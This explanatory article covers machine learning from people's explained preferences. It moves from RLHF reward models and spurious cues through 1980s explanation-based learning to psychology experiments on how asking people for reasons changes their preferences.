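# Learning from people's explanations of their preferences

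## What an explanation adds to a preference

Learning from explained preferences is a group of machine learning methods in which a person judges a system's outputs and explains why, and the system trains on both the judgment and the explanation. Developers of chatbots, image generators and robots usually use only the judgment. They show people two outputs side by side, ask which is better, and train on the answers. For language models, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

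For these methods, an explanation is broadly anything a person provides beyond a verdict to show what the verdict is based on. An explanation attached to a single labeled example is called a rationale. The person who labels or compares the examples is called an annotator.

### From comparisons to scores

A preference comparison is a judgment that one of two options is better, collected as a training example. Developers rely on comparisons because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The chosen answer may be poor or even incorrect, because it only has to be better than the other option. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the annotator prefers it. An early one at Anthropic offered an eight-step scale, but the researchers reduced each rating to a binary choice before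 training.

A reward model is a model that learns from such comparisons to give each option a single score. Developers then adjust the chatbot or robot so that its outputs score highly, which means that the score stands in for human judgment on outputs that nobody has compared. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If options A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is

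$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. From the difference of 1.5, the formula gives A an 82 percent chance of being chosen. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change this probability because, as Lambert points out, only differences matter. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the comparisons. The loss for this comparison is 0.20 if the annotator chose A and 1.70 if the annotator chose B, in which case training raises B's score relative to A's.

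### What one bit leaves open

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box big enough to store toys. Every training pair shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large red box, so the choices alone can't show whether size or color matters.

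Suppose a box's score is the sum of a weight for size, if it is large, and a weight for redness, if it is red. Every training pair compares a large red box with a small blue one, so the score difference is always $w_{\text{size}} + w_{\text{red}}$, and the data can determine only that sum. Weights of 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 1.5 and 1.5 all give the preferred box a 95 percent chance of being chosen, and another thousand pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them. Comparing a large blue box with a small red one would, because the score difference is then $w_{\text{size}} - w_{\text{red}}$. The large box has a 95 percent chance under the first set of weights, 5 percent under the second, and 50 percent under the third.

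Real data are messier, but the problem is general. Many reward functions fit any set of comparisons, however large, so a feature that has no bearing on quality can look exactly like one that matters, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues note in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026).

Redness in this example is a spurious cue, a feature that goes along with the right answer in the training data but is not what makes it right. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, give a test for spurious cues, which is to change only the feature and ask whether the label should change too. Repainting a box doesn't change how many toys it holds, but shrinking it does. Correlations in the data cannot settle the question, so the test needs an intervention or somebody who understands the task.

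A spurious cue does no visible harm until a distribution shift, a change between training and test data, makes the cue vanish or reverse. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training, so agents can learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

Optimizing a learned reward can also create the shift by itself. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 synthetic comparisons. The models predicted held-out comparisons with 93 to 98 percent accuracy. Robots that maximized the learned rewards reached a target in 10 percent of trials, fed a patient in 60 percent and scratched an itch in 1 percent, compared with 83, 99 and 97 percent for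 robots that had the true reward. In the feeding task, nearly all the example movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to use the signed distance between spoon and mouth, so the robot received more reward for moving the spoon past the mouth to behind the patient's head. Held-out accuracy did not reveal this error because the held-out movements also came from the front.

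*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness as possible cues in chatbot answers. In 2,500 comparisons from a commonly used training set, annotators picked the answer with a list 65.5 percent of the time when the other had none. The researchers then rewrote answers to change one feature while keeping the others as constant as possible, and asked both people and reward models to choose between versions. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15 percent of cases for lists, so people may simply like lists. They disagreed more than half the time for jargon and vagueness, which makes these better candidates for spurious cues.

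Developers can penalize a cue once they have found it. Lamparth and colleagues penalized length when training a small language model. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. A penalty rules out only one wrong account of what mattered, while a person who explains a preference tries to give the right one.

### Five forms of explanation

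*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) includes a real comparison in which the annotator's reason is hard to guess. A user asks for interesting flavorings to mix with beef patties. The first answer mentions that people have used mayonnaise, mustard and other condiments, and adds that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The second says the user might be looking for something like a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The annotator chose the first, and may have liked the joke, the familiar condiments, or the echo of the user's word "interesting". Suppose, for illustration, that the annotator disliked the second answer because it guessed at the request instead of making a suggestion. Five kinds of explanation could convey this reason.

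| Form | What the annotator might supply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted passage | A mark over "I wonder if you're looking for" in the rejected answer | Why those words count against it |
| Written reason | "The second one guesses what I want; the first gives me ideas." | How the sentence maps onto anything the model computes |
| Named feature | Directness: first answer better. Humor: irrelevant. | Whatever is missing from the list of features |
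| General rule | "Prefer an answer that makes a suggestion to one that guesses at the request." | Exceptions, such as a question too vague to answer |
| Edited example | A new second answer, "Try a teriyaki marinade, or a Cajun mix," which now wins | Which of the changed words made the difference |

Highlighting can only point at what is already in the text. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations, gives an example in which one sentence puts a dog on a race track and another puts it in a yard. The sentences conflict because people seldom have a race track in their yard, but that reason appears in neither sentence, so only a written explanation can state it. The review also warns that instructions usually ask annotators for enough evidence to support the label, and seldom for all of it. An unmarked word may therefore still have mattered.

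Highlights take fairly little extra work. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, timed four people who sorted movie reviews into positive and negative. Three of them took roughly twice as long when they also marked passages, and the fourth took more than four times as long. In the researchers' view, the overhead is low because anyone who classifies a review has already had to find some evidence in it.

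In *DesignPref* (2025), thirteen designers together wrote 1,378 reasons for their earlier choices between app screens, spending about three hours each. Each reason took under two minutes on average and cost about 44 cents at the study's hourly rate.

When people name the features that mattered to them, a learner can infer more preferences from each comparison. In the method from *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), annotators say which features mattered, and the learner infers that the ones they leave out did not. The method then swaps the values of the irrelevant features between the two options and keeps the preference the same. In the box example, "size mattered" adds a preference for a large blue box over a small red one, which is the comparison that the data lacked. In a study with 36 participants, those who judged every feature separately took longer than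 those who only compared, and found the task more frustrating. Those who compared and also described the important features in words showed no significant increase in time or frustration, but with 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in either.

An annotator writes a general rule once, and it then applies to examples the annotator never saw. In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) converted written explanations into labeling functions, small programs that vote on an example's label or abstain. Their users trained comparably good classifiers 5 to 100 times faster with explanations than with labels alone.

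Editing is the slowest of the five per example. Kaushik and colleagues paid workers 65 cents per revision to reverse the sentiment of a movie review with as few changes as possible, and found in pilot studies that each revision took about five minutes. The resulting counterfactually revised example is also the most direct of the five, because the annotator carries out the intervention that separates a spurious cue from a real one.

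### Three uses in training

*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) sorts training methods by the role they give the explanation. The explanation can be an extra input, so that the model predicts the verdict from the two answers about beef patties and the written reason. Someone must then write a reason for every new pair, unless the system retrieves or generates one. Reasons also tend to reveal the verdict. A model that receives "the second one guesses what I want" can predict the verdict almost without the answers, and its high accuracy then reflects the annotator's work.

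When the explanation is used as a target, the model must predict it alongside the verdict. After training, the model doesn't need to be given explanations. But a model can learn to produce sensible reasons without changing its verdicts, and Hase and Bansal report that earlier attempts to use written explanations as targets had not improved task performance.

The last use of an explanation is to constrain what the model may depend on. Zaidan and colleagues deleted highlighted passages from each review and required the classifier to be less confident about what was left. Hwang and colleagues used written reasons to constrain a reward model in simulated robot tasks that pit size against color. The annotator doesn't have to provide anything at test time, but somebody has to decide how to turn a phrase such as "guesses what I want" into a restriction on the model.

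Researchers disagree about which role is best. Hase and Bansal favored using explanations as inputs. Their system, which retrieves explanations of past examples, exceeded 95 percent accuracy on an artificial task where models without explanations stayed below 65 percent, but it brought no improvement on three existing datasets. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) favored using explanations as targets. In its experiments, also giving agents the explanations as inputs was harmful, presumably because the agents could copy them without learning the task.

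### Faithful and plausible explanations

All three uses assume that the explanation is good, which can mean either faithful or plausible. An explanation is faithful if it gives the real reason for the judgment, and plausible if it sounds convincing, whether or not it was the real reason. Wiegreffe and Marasović draw this distinction for models' explanations of their own outputs, but it applies equally to people. "The second one guesses what I want" is a plausible explanation, but it is unfaithful if the choice was actually based on the joke about mayonnaise, and a reader couldn't tell from the sentence. Eye tracking of the same comparison shows attention concentrated on the joke, but this doesn't prove that the joke decided the choice, because people also stare at things that puzzle them.

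An explanation's faithfulness is easier to check when the experimenter has introduced the cause of the preference. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), AI judges compared speech recordings in which the researchers had altered features such as loudness and silence. The judges' written reasons often used generic language from a scoring guide and did not name the altered feature.

An unfaithful reason can still be useful. An annotator choosing a box for storing toys may be drawn to the red one by its color but sincerely say that size is what matters, and be right. A reward model that follows the stated reason would serve the annotator better than one that reproduces the choice. But the same reason would mislead anyone trying to predict the annotator's next choice.

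### Two hopes and two worries

The first hope is that explanations will let learners use fewer examples. Zaidan and colleagues describe the learner's task as "credit assignment", because many features of a text could be responsible for its label, and finding the responsible ones normally takes a great deal of data. An annotator can narrow the search by highlighting the relevant part of the text. Hase and Bansal question how much this helps, since a large language model may already know, or be able to infer, whatever the annotator would explain. This concern grows as models become more capable.

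The second hope is that explanations improve behavior under distribution shift, which they could do even where they don't save data. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) measures how much a rationale reveals about the verdict once the prompt and both answers are known. An uninformative rationale adds nothing, and a perfectly informative one adds most when the prompt and answers alone leave the verdict at even odds. By this measure, a reason would add nothing in the box data, where the pair already determines the verdict, even though only the reason shows whether the preference was based on size or color.

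However, explanations are noisy. Annotators mark too much or too little, phrase things loosely, and read the same words in opposite ways. In the movie reviews, one annotator highlighted four passages as support for a positive verdict, and another highlighted parts of the same passages as support for a negative one. One of the passages began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

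The other worry is post-hoc rationalization, where a person makes a judgment and then invents a reason that played no part in it. This could have happened in *DesignPref*, where designers saw their earlier choices and then explained them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often construct a preference on the spot from contextual cues. In that case, they may have no settled grounds to report, however well they know their own minds. A wrong reason can also do more damage than no reason. If an annotator wants a large box, a reward model that gives equal weight to size and redness picks the large box half the time when the colors swap. If the annotator credits the color instead, and training enforces that reason, the model picks the large box 5 percent of the time.

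## Explanation-based learning: generalizing from one explained example

A wrong reason does less damage if the learner can check it. In the 1980s, researchers built programs that could prove their reasons. In explanation-based learning, a program works out for itself why a single example belongs to a category, then uses the proof to decide which features of the example matter. It needs a set of rules about its subject to construct the proof.

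Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, unified several such programs under one method, which they named explanation-based generalization (EBG). They contrasted EBG, which needs only one example and can justify its conclusions, with learners that look for what many examples have in common. Those learners can't justify their conclusions, because examples may share a feature by accident.

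### Four inputs and a proof

An EBG program takes four inputs. The goal concept defines the category the program should learn to recognize, and the training example is one member of that category. The domain theory is a set of rules and facts about the subject. The operationality criterion specifies which terms the finished rule may contain, so that the program can apply the rule easily.

In one of the paper's examples, stacking $x$ on $y$ is by definition safe if $y$ is not fragile or if $x$ is lighter than $y$. The training example is a red box on a blue end table. The box has volume 1 and density 0.1, and the box and table have different owners. According to the domain theory, an object's weight is its volume times its density, an object is lighter than another if it weighs less, and an end table weighs 5 by default. The finished rule may contain only terms that describe examples, such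 as volume, density and color, and a few that are easy to evaluate, such as "less than".

The program first proves that the example fits the definition. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and the table weighs 5, so the box is lighter and the stack is safe.

This proof is about one box and one table. To generalize it, the program works backward from the goal, replacing each conclusion with the conditions that the proof used to reach it. This procedure is a form of goal regression:

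$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Safe}(x,y) &\Leftarrow \text{Lighter}(x,y)\\
&\Leftarrow \text{Weight}(x,w_1)\wedge\text{Weight}(y,w_2)\wedge w_1<w_2\\
&\Leftarrow \text{Volume}(x,v)\wedge\text{Density}(x,d)\wedge\text{EndTable}(y)\wedge vd<5
\end{aligned}$$

In words, an object can safely go on an end table if its volume times its density is less than 5.

| Feature of the example | Role in the proof | In the general rule |
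|---|---|---|
| The box has volume 1 and density 0.1 | Gives the box's weight | Any volume and density whose product is below 5 |
| The lower object is an end table | Gives the table's weight | Kept as it is |
| The upper object is a box | None | Dropped |
| The colors are red and blue | None | Dropped |
| The objects have different owners | None | Dropped |

Unlike the toy-box comparisons, this single example is enough to discard color, because nothing in the domain theory connects color with weight.

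Mitchell and colleagues show why a proof can't always be generalized simply by replacing its constants with variables, as some earlier programs did. The condition $vd<5$ combines terms from different parts of the proof, and the 5 must stay 5. A learner that only compared examples would have to consider vast numbers of simpler features before trying this one.

The rule covers only cases that the same proof covers. A box weighing 6 may be safe on a sturdy end table, but the rule doesn't apply because the proof didn't use the part of the definition about fragility.

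### How far to generalize

DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, thought that EBG often kept too much detail. Their program learned about kidnapping from a short story. In the story, John forces Mary into his car at gunpoint, locks her in a hotel room, telephones her millionaire father and exchanges her for $250,000. EBG would drop the detail that Mary is wearing blue jeans, because it plays no part in the explanation, but would keep the telephone call, because that is how the father learns of the demand. The resulting concept of kidnapping would require a telephone, although a ransom note would do just as well.

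The stacking rule has a similar flaw. Suppose the domain theory includes a default weight of 1 for ashtrays. The theory then implies that an ashtray can go on an end table. The learned rule can't show this if the ashtray's density is unknown, because it always calculates weight from volume and density.

DeJong and Mooney's solution relied on schemata, general plans already stored in the program, such as capturing someone or striking a bargain. When part of an explanation is a routine instance of a known schema, the program keeps the schema and discards the details. It generalizes the gun to any means of capture, the telephone to any means of communication, and the father to anyone close enough to the victim to pay.

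They also objected to treating operationality as a fixed list of terms, because the same term can be easy to evaluate in one case and very hard in another. For example, it is easy to determine whether "2 + 2 = 4" is provable, but in 1986 nobody knew whether Fermat's last theorem was. They argued that a rule is usable if the program can apply it, and that the rules a program can apply change as it learns.

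Their third major concern was that Mitchell and colleagues didn't specify whether the program should find the whole explanation itself or get help from watching an expert. Following somebody else's solution takes much less searching. For example, the hint "try tungsten" would greatly help a program design an electric light. But experts can be inefficient, so the program should improve on what it observes. In one robot task, the demonstration used two slow straight-line movements and a rotation to position a part, and the program could replace all three with one faster movement.

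More general rules apply to more cases, but they leave more to work out each time. In *Book Review* (1991), which discusses Steven Minton's book on a planning program, Zito-Wolf noted little evidence for always reducing a rule to the most basic terms, as EBG does. The best level of generality depends on how the program will use the rule, so it has to be found by experiment.

### Whether deduction counts as learning

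Every conclusion an EBG program reaches already follows from its domain theory. The stacking rule followed from the theory before the program received an example, so it is fair to ask whether the program learned anything.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that the program only reformulates what it already knows implicitly, but argue that this can still be a substantial achievement. The rules of chess imply the best strategy, for example, but a beginner who knows the rules still has a great deal to learn. Because the program only reformulates its knowledge, EBG also needs an operationality criterion. Without one, the program could return the original definition unchanged.

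The reply also explains why the program needs an example. In another of the paper's tasks, the program turns a functional definition of a cup, as a stable, liftable, open vessel, into a description that a vision system can use. Without an example, the program would have to work out every possible cup design, including many the vision system would never encounter. A real cup shows the program which consequences of the theory are worth deriving.

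*Learning at the Knowledge Level* (Dietterich, 1986) analyzes learning using Allen Newell's idea of describing a computer system by what it knows, regardless of how it stores that knowledge. Described this way, some learning programs never change. Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* separates systems that gain knowledge from those that only become more efficient. EBG with a complete theory only makes a system more efficient. A system that learns people's preferences has to gain knowledge, because nothing it starts with implies what a particular person will prefer.

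### The utility problem

EBG doesn't always make a program more efficient, either. Minton (1988) pointed out in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning* that a learned rule is useful only if it saves more time in total than the program spends checking whether it applies. Suppose each check takes 2 milliseconds, and the rule saves 100 milliseconds when it applies. If it applies at one decision in 20, the program spends 40 milliseconds on checks for every 100 it saves, but if it applies at only one in 100, the program spends 200 milliseconds for the same saving.

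Learning can make a program slower, which is called the utility problem. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* distinguishes slowdowns caused by individual rules that take a lot of computation to check from those caused by accumulating many rules.

Minton's program, PRODIGY, learned rules for choosing or rejecting steps while it made a plan. It estimated how much planning time each rule added and how much it saved, and discarded rules that added more than they saved. Zito-Wolf reports that it typically kept only about 20 percent of the rules. Minton tested it on stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. The remaining rules made planning two to three times faster, nearly as fast as with rules written by hand. Most of the useful rules came from explaining failures and conflicts between goals, and few came from explaining successes.

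Zito-Wolf had reservations about these results. Rules that remove options at every decision should save exponentially more time as problems get larger, but the data did not clearly show this. Minton had also arranged the training problems from easy to hard because the program learned better rules from simple problems, and a program in ordinary use might not get problems in that order.

Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, found a more serious weakness. PRODIGY estimated how much time a rule would save from a single example and ignored interactions between rules. As a result, it could be as much as ten times slower than before learning. Their system, COMPOSER, adopted a rule only after tests on a series of problems gave statistical evidence that it would help alongside the rules already in use. They compared it with four other ways of selecting rules, training on 100 problems at a time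 in three domains. COMPOSER did best in all three, in one case by adopting no rules.

The experiment also tested a proposed reason for PRODIGY's successes. According to *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, the program depends on finding nonrecursive explanations, which never derive a fact from another fact of the same type. Gratch and DeJong found that selecting rules by this criterion was less reliable than measuring their effects. A system could derive a rule from one example but needed many more to determine whether the rule was worth keeping.

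### Incomplete, intractable and wrong theories

The utility problem can arise even with a perfect domain theory, and most domain theories are imperfect. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that few real tasks have a domain theory strong enough for EBG.

Some theories are incomplete. Economic theory isn't enough to prove why a particular stock doubled in a year, but it can still help a learner decide where to look, by suggesting that the company's cash reserves might be relevant and that its president's middle initial probably isn't. Other theories are intractable, meaning that they contain the answer but deriving it would take too much computation. For example, the rules of chess determine whether a given opening move leads to at least a draw, but proving it from the rules is impractical.

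A theory can also contradict itself. If the volume and density of an end table are known, the stacking theory gives it both a calculated weight and a default weight, and the two may differ.

Errors in the theory can be more dangerous than gaps because the program can still complete its proof. For example, the learned rule would allow a box weighing 4 on top of a fragile end table that actually weighs 3, because the rule compares the box's weight with the default weight of 5.

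DeJong and Mooney described a similar mistake with cups. A program with a rule that suitcases are liftable because of their handles might accept a cup with a suitcase handle across the top, which would be hard to drink from. They proposed that after such a failure, the program could search its proof for the assumption that caused it, but they knew of no system that did this yet.

### Explanations as slopes

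Another response to imperfect theories was to combine them with data. Michael Lebowitz's UNIMEM looked for patterns in the voting records of members of Congress, such as support for farm subsidies among midwesterners, and then tried to explain them with a domain theory. In *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning for Robot Control*, Mitchell and Thrun learned the theory itself from data.

Their robot had a neural network for each of its actions, trained to predict what would happen next. These networks served as the domain theory. The robot used them to learn an evaluation function $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$.

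After each series of actions, the program used the networks to predict the same series in retrospect. This prediction was the explanation. It then calculated how the final reward would change if each feature of an earlier state had been slightly different. For a series of three actions, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{s_1}R=\frac{\partial M_3(s_3)}{\partial s_3}\,\frac{\partial M_2(s_2)}{\partial s_2}\,\frac{\partial M_1(s_1)}{\partial s_1},$$

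where $M_k$ is the network for the $k$th action and the last network also predicts the reward. The program then fitted $Q$ to these slopes as well as to the rewards.

Thrun and Mitchell (1993), in *Integrating Inductive Neural Network Learning and Explanation-Based Learning*, explain that the slopes replace the conditions that symbolic methods extract from a proof. In the stacking example, the margin of safety is $5-vd$, so at a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, its slope is −0.1 with respect to volume, −1 with respect to density, and 0 with respect to color. The zero slope means that color is irrelevant, as did its absence from the proof. However, a slope holds only near one example, whereas the symbolic rule applies to every end table.

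Montana State University's *Combining Inductive and Analytical Learning* gives the standard way to train a network on both values and slopes, which is to minimize

$$E=\sum_i\Big[\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2+\mu\sum_j\Big(g_{ij}-\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial x_j}\Big)^2\Big].$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct value for example $i$, $g_{ij}$ is the target slope for its feature $j$, and $\mu$ determines how much the slopes count. Mitchell and Thrun weighted the slopes by how accurately the action networks had predicted the states the robot reached. They multiplied the accuracies of successive predictions, so three predictions with an accuracy of 0.9 each would give the slopes a weight of about 0.73 relative to the rewards.

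They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or the walls. They compared nine domain theories, whose networks had trained on 5 to 8,192 examples each. The method needed fewer attempts than learning from rewards alone, but this advantage shrank gradually as the theories got worse, until the two performed equally well. The evidence is limited, since the simulation had no noise and each performance curve averaged only three runs. The program also estimated $Q$ by interpolating between stored examples in these tests, although they report using a neural network successfully on a real robot.

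The weighting assumes that a network with accurate predictions also has accurate slopes. Mitchell and Thrun call this a heuristic and leave open how generally it holds. There is reason for caution, because Tien and colleagues studied a feeding robot whose reward model predicted well but rewarded the wrong movement.

### From theories to people

In all of these methods, the machine constructs the explanation from a theory and can check it. A symbolic program can verify each step of its proof against the rules, and Mitchell and Thrun's robot could compare its predictions with what happened. Later methods take the explanation from a person and usually have no theory to check it against. These include modern methods that penalize a network's slopes with respect to features that the person marks as irrelevant.

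For preferences, even the goal concept is missing, because the system is trying to learn what makes an answer better. EBG can prove that a stack is safe because it starts with a definition of safety. No one has a definition of "the better answer" that would prove an answer about beef patties is worse because it guesses at the request.

ANALOGY, a program by Patrick Winston and colleagues, came closer to this situation. It learned about cups without general rules, using a library of examples with notes about what caused what. According to one note, a brick is stable because of its flat bottom. Given a cup with a flat bottom, the program inferred that the cup was stable for the same reason, then extended the inference to flat-bottomed objects in general. Mitchell and colleagues call the result a plausible explanation, not a proof. A reward model generalizes in a similar way if it learns from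 "the second one guesses what I want" to mark down every answer that guesses.

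## Asking for reasons and how the request changes the preference

An explanation-based learning program can analyze an example without changing it, but asking a person to explain a preference may change that preference. Developers who want explanations therefore have to decide whether to take that risk, and whether annotators should think about their reasons before or after giving a verdict.

### Jams, courses and posters

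Much of the concern goes back to a taste test in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), which compared 49 college students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. According to a protocol for the experiment published by Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, each student tasted five jams, which the experts had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th. Half the students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their college major. The experimenter threw these notes away. A second experimenter, who didn't know which students had analyzed their reasons, then asked for the ratings.

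The researchers calculated the correlation between each student's ranking of the jams and the experts' ranking, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship. *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks in The MIT Press Reader, reports a correlation of 0.55 for students who gave no reasons and 0.11 for those who did. A student who ranked the experts' five jams in the order 2, 3, 1, 5, 4 would have a rank correlation of 0.6, and one who ranked them 2, 5, 1, 4, 3 would have 0.1.

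In Wilson and Schooler's other experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analyzed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's did. Evaluating every attribute also made students see less difference between the courses. Asking annotators to judge an answer feature by feature may have the same effect.

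Disagreeing with experts does no harm if people are happy with what they choose. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore let 43 students choose a poster to keep. Two of the five posters showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the other three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Twenty of the 21 students who gave no reasons chose a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster.

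The researchers telephoned the students about 25 days later. They asked whether the students still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. Students who had analyzed their reasons were less satisfied, averaging 0.26 below the mean on a standardized scale, while the others averaged 0.26 above it. They had liked their chosen posters as much as the others did at the start, so their satisfaction seems to have fallen afterward.

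### Reasons that are easy to say

Wilson and colleagues argue that people often don't know exactly why they like something. When asked, they give reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible. They then give more weight to the features they mentioned, and their preference shifts to match. Once they stop thinking about reasons, they return to their usual way of judging and may regret a choice they made from the shifted preference.

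The students' notes fit this account. On average, they gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, although the control group didn't much like those posters. The attitude expressed in a student's reasons also had an average correlation of 0.93 with her later ratings.

Asking for reasons could reverse a person's choice between two answers if it leads them to give more weight to qualities that are easy to describe. Suppose one chatbot answer has a better tone, which is hard to describe, and the other has more detail, which is easy to point out. If the better tone is worth 2 points and the extra detail 1, the Bradley–Terry model gives the first answer a 73 percent chance of being chosen. If asking for reasons swaps these weights, that chance falls to 27 percent. A reward model trained on the new choices would learn to favor detail over tone, even if its training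 data didn't include the reasons.

The wording of the request can also matter. *Is Aesthetic Experience Possible?* (2014) reports an experiment with two paintings, one representational and one abstract. People preferred the abstract painting when they had to give reasons for disliking the paintings, but preferred the representational one when asked a different question. This may be because a recognizable scene gives people more to say, whether for or against it. Annotators asked what is wrong with two answers could therefore prefer a different answer than if they were asked what is good about them.

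Under this mechanism, giving reasons doesn't always change a preference. Someone who likes a painting and can think only of good things to say about it will keep liking it, even if those things had nothing to do with the original reaction. Wilson and colleagues expect little change for simple objects such as can openers, because the plausible reasons for liking one are probably the real ones. They also cite evidence that people can focus on their feelings without disrupting them, as long as they don't try to explain them.

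Knowing the subject may also make people's preferences less likely to change when they are asked for reasons. Among students who had taken fewer art courses, the average rating of the paintings was 7.39 out of 9 without reasons and 5.56 with them. Among those who had taken more, it was 6.25 and 6.50. This suggests using annotators who know the subject, but the evidence is weak because the difference between the two groups was only marginally significant and the researchers lacked data on art courses for eight students.

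### How far to trust these experiments

Newell and Shanks point out that most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions. By then, they may have confused or forgotten the tastes and relied on whatever was easiest to recall. In an early version of the experiment, five students explained their reaction to each jam right after tasting it, and their ratings agreed more closely with the experts', but that sample is too small to settle the matter. The objection applies less to chatbot answers, which annotators can reread while they write.

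Their other objection is that the students may have matched their ratings to their reasons because they expected the experimenters to check for consistency. The experimenters threw away the notes and collected the ratings anonymously, which should have reduced this pressure, though people may also want to be consistent for their own sake. The concern for annotation remains either way, because an annotator who changes a verdict to fit a written reason changes the training data.

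Independent replications would help, but they are hard to find. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, which pairs published findings with attempts to repeat them, covers 145 studies from the journal that published the jam experiment, but not the jam experiment itself. There may be attempts that the atlas doesn't list. Still, the best-known result is based on 49 students, and the poster study came from some of the same researchers.

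A separate group did find a similar change in what people value. In *Differential impact of affective and cognitive attributes on preference*, Wang, Chan and colleagues (2015) asked students to rate imaginary apartments. One had pleasant features, such as a view of a park and a kind landlord, and another had practical ones, such as a shorter journey to work. In an experiment with 180 students, those who rated immediately gave the pleasant apartment 6.12 out of 10 and the practical one 5.32. Those who first wrote down advantages and disadvantages gave the pleasant apartment 5.10 and the practical one 6.08. In an earlier experiment with fewer attributes, writing down advantages and disadvantages made no clear difference compared with rating immediately. Wang and colleagues don't claim that either way of choosing is better.

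These results also don't show that people should avoid thinking. According to Newell and Shanks, some early experiments suggested that people make better complex decisions after a distraction than after careful thought. A later experiment with almost 400 participants found no such advantage. About 60 percent chose the best option, regardless of how they had spent the time before choosing.

### Before or after the verdict

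Thinking about reasons beforehand can also change moral judgments. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, ran three experiments with 165, 249 and 503 participants. Each participant read 48 short stories and judged whether the action in each was acceptable. A moral norm prohibited the action in half the stories and required it in the other half. In half the stories of each kind, the action would do more good than harm. Some participants had to think of reasons to justify their answers, while others had to follow their first reaction.

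The researchers analyzed the answers with a model that has three parameters. $C$ is the chance that a person judges by the consequences. If the person doesn't, $N$ is the chance of following the norm. If the person does neither, $I$ is the chance of rejecting the action because of a general preference for doing nothing. When a norm prohibits an action whose benefits outweigh its costs, the chance of approval is

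$$P(\text{approve})=C+(1-C)(1-N)(1-I).$$

Thinking about reasons raised $N$ in all three experiments, from 0.40 to 0.49, from 0.56 to 0.62, and from 0.61 to 0.67. The effects on $C$ and $I$ were inconsistent. With the estimates from the third experiment, the formula gives a 35 percent chance of approval for people who thought about reasons and 40 percent for those who followed their first reaction. This difference is modest but could matter for training data about harmful requests.

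Extra thinking time doesn't seem to explain the result. In the third experiment, $N$ was 0.59 for people who paused to think about their gut reactions, slightly lower than for people who just followed their gut reactions. However, only the people who thought about reasons expected to explain their answers at the end, so the experiments can't separate the effect of thinking about reasons from the effect of expecting to explain them.

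Reasons have much less influence once someone has decided. Ng and colleagues cite a series of studies by Stanley and colleagues, who asked people to judge a moral dilemma and then evaluate reasons for the option they had chosen, the one they had rejected, or both. People rarely changed their decisions, even when the reasons favored the option they had rejected.

Asking for reasons after people choose thus keeps the request from changing their choice, but it leaves more room for post-hoc rationalization. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* notes that when experimenters secretly switched jams, tasters have even given reasons for choosing the one they hadn't chosen.

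Annotators also judge many pairs in a row, so explaining one choice may influence the next. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), people compared apologies from chatbots and explained each choice immediately after making it. Many said they liked an apology because it explained what had gone wrong. Someone who has just written this may start looking for explanations in the next pair. The study didn't test whether asking for reasons changed people's choices. Collecting all the choices before mentioning reasons would avoid this problem, but annotators might then forget why they made some of them.

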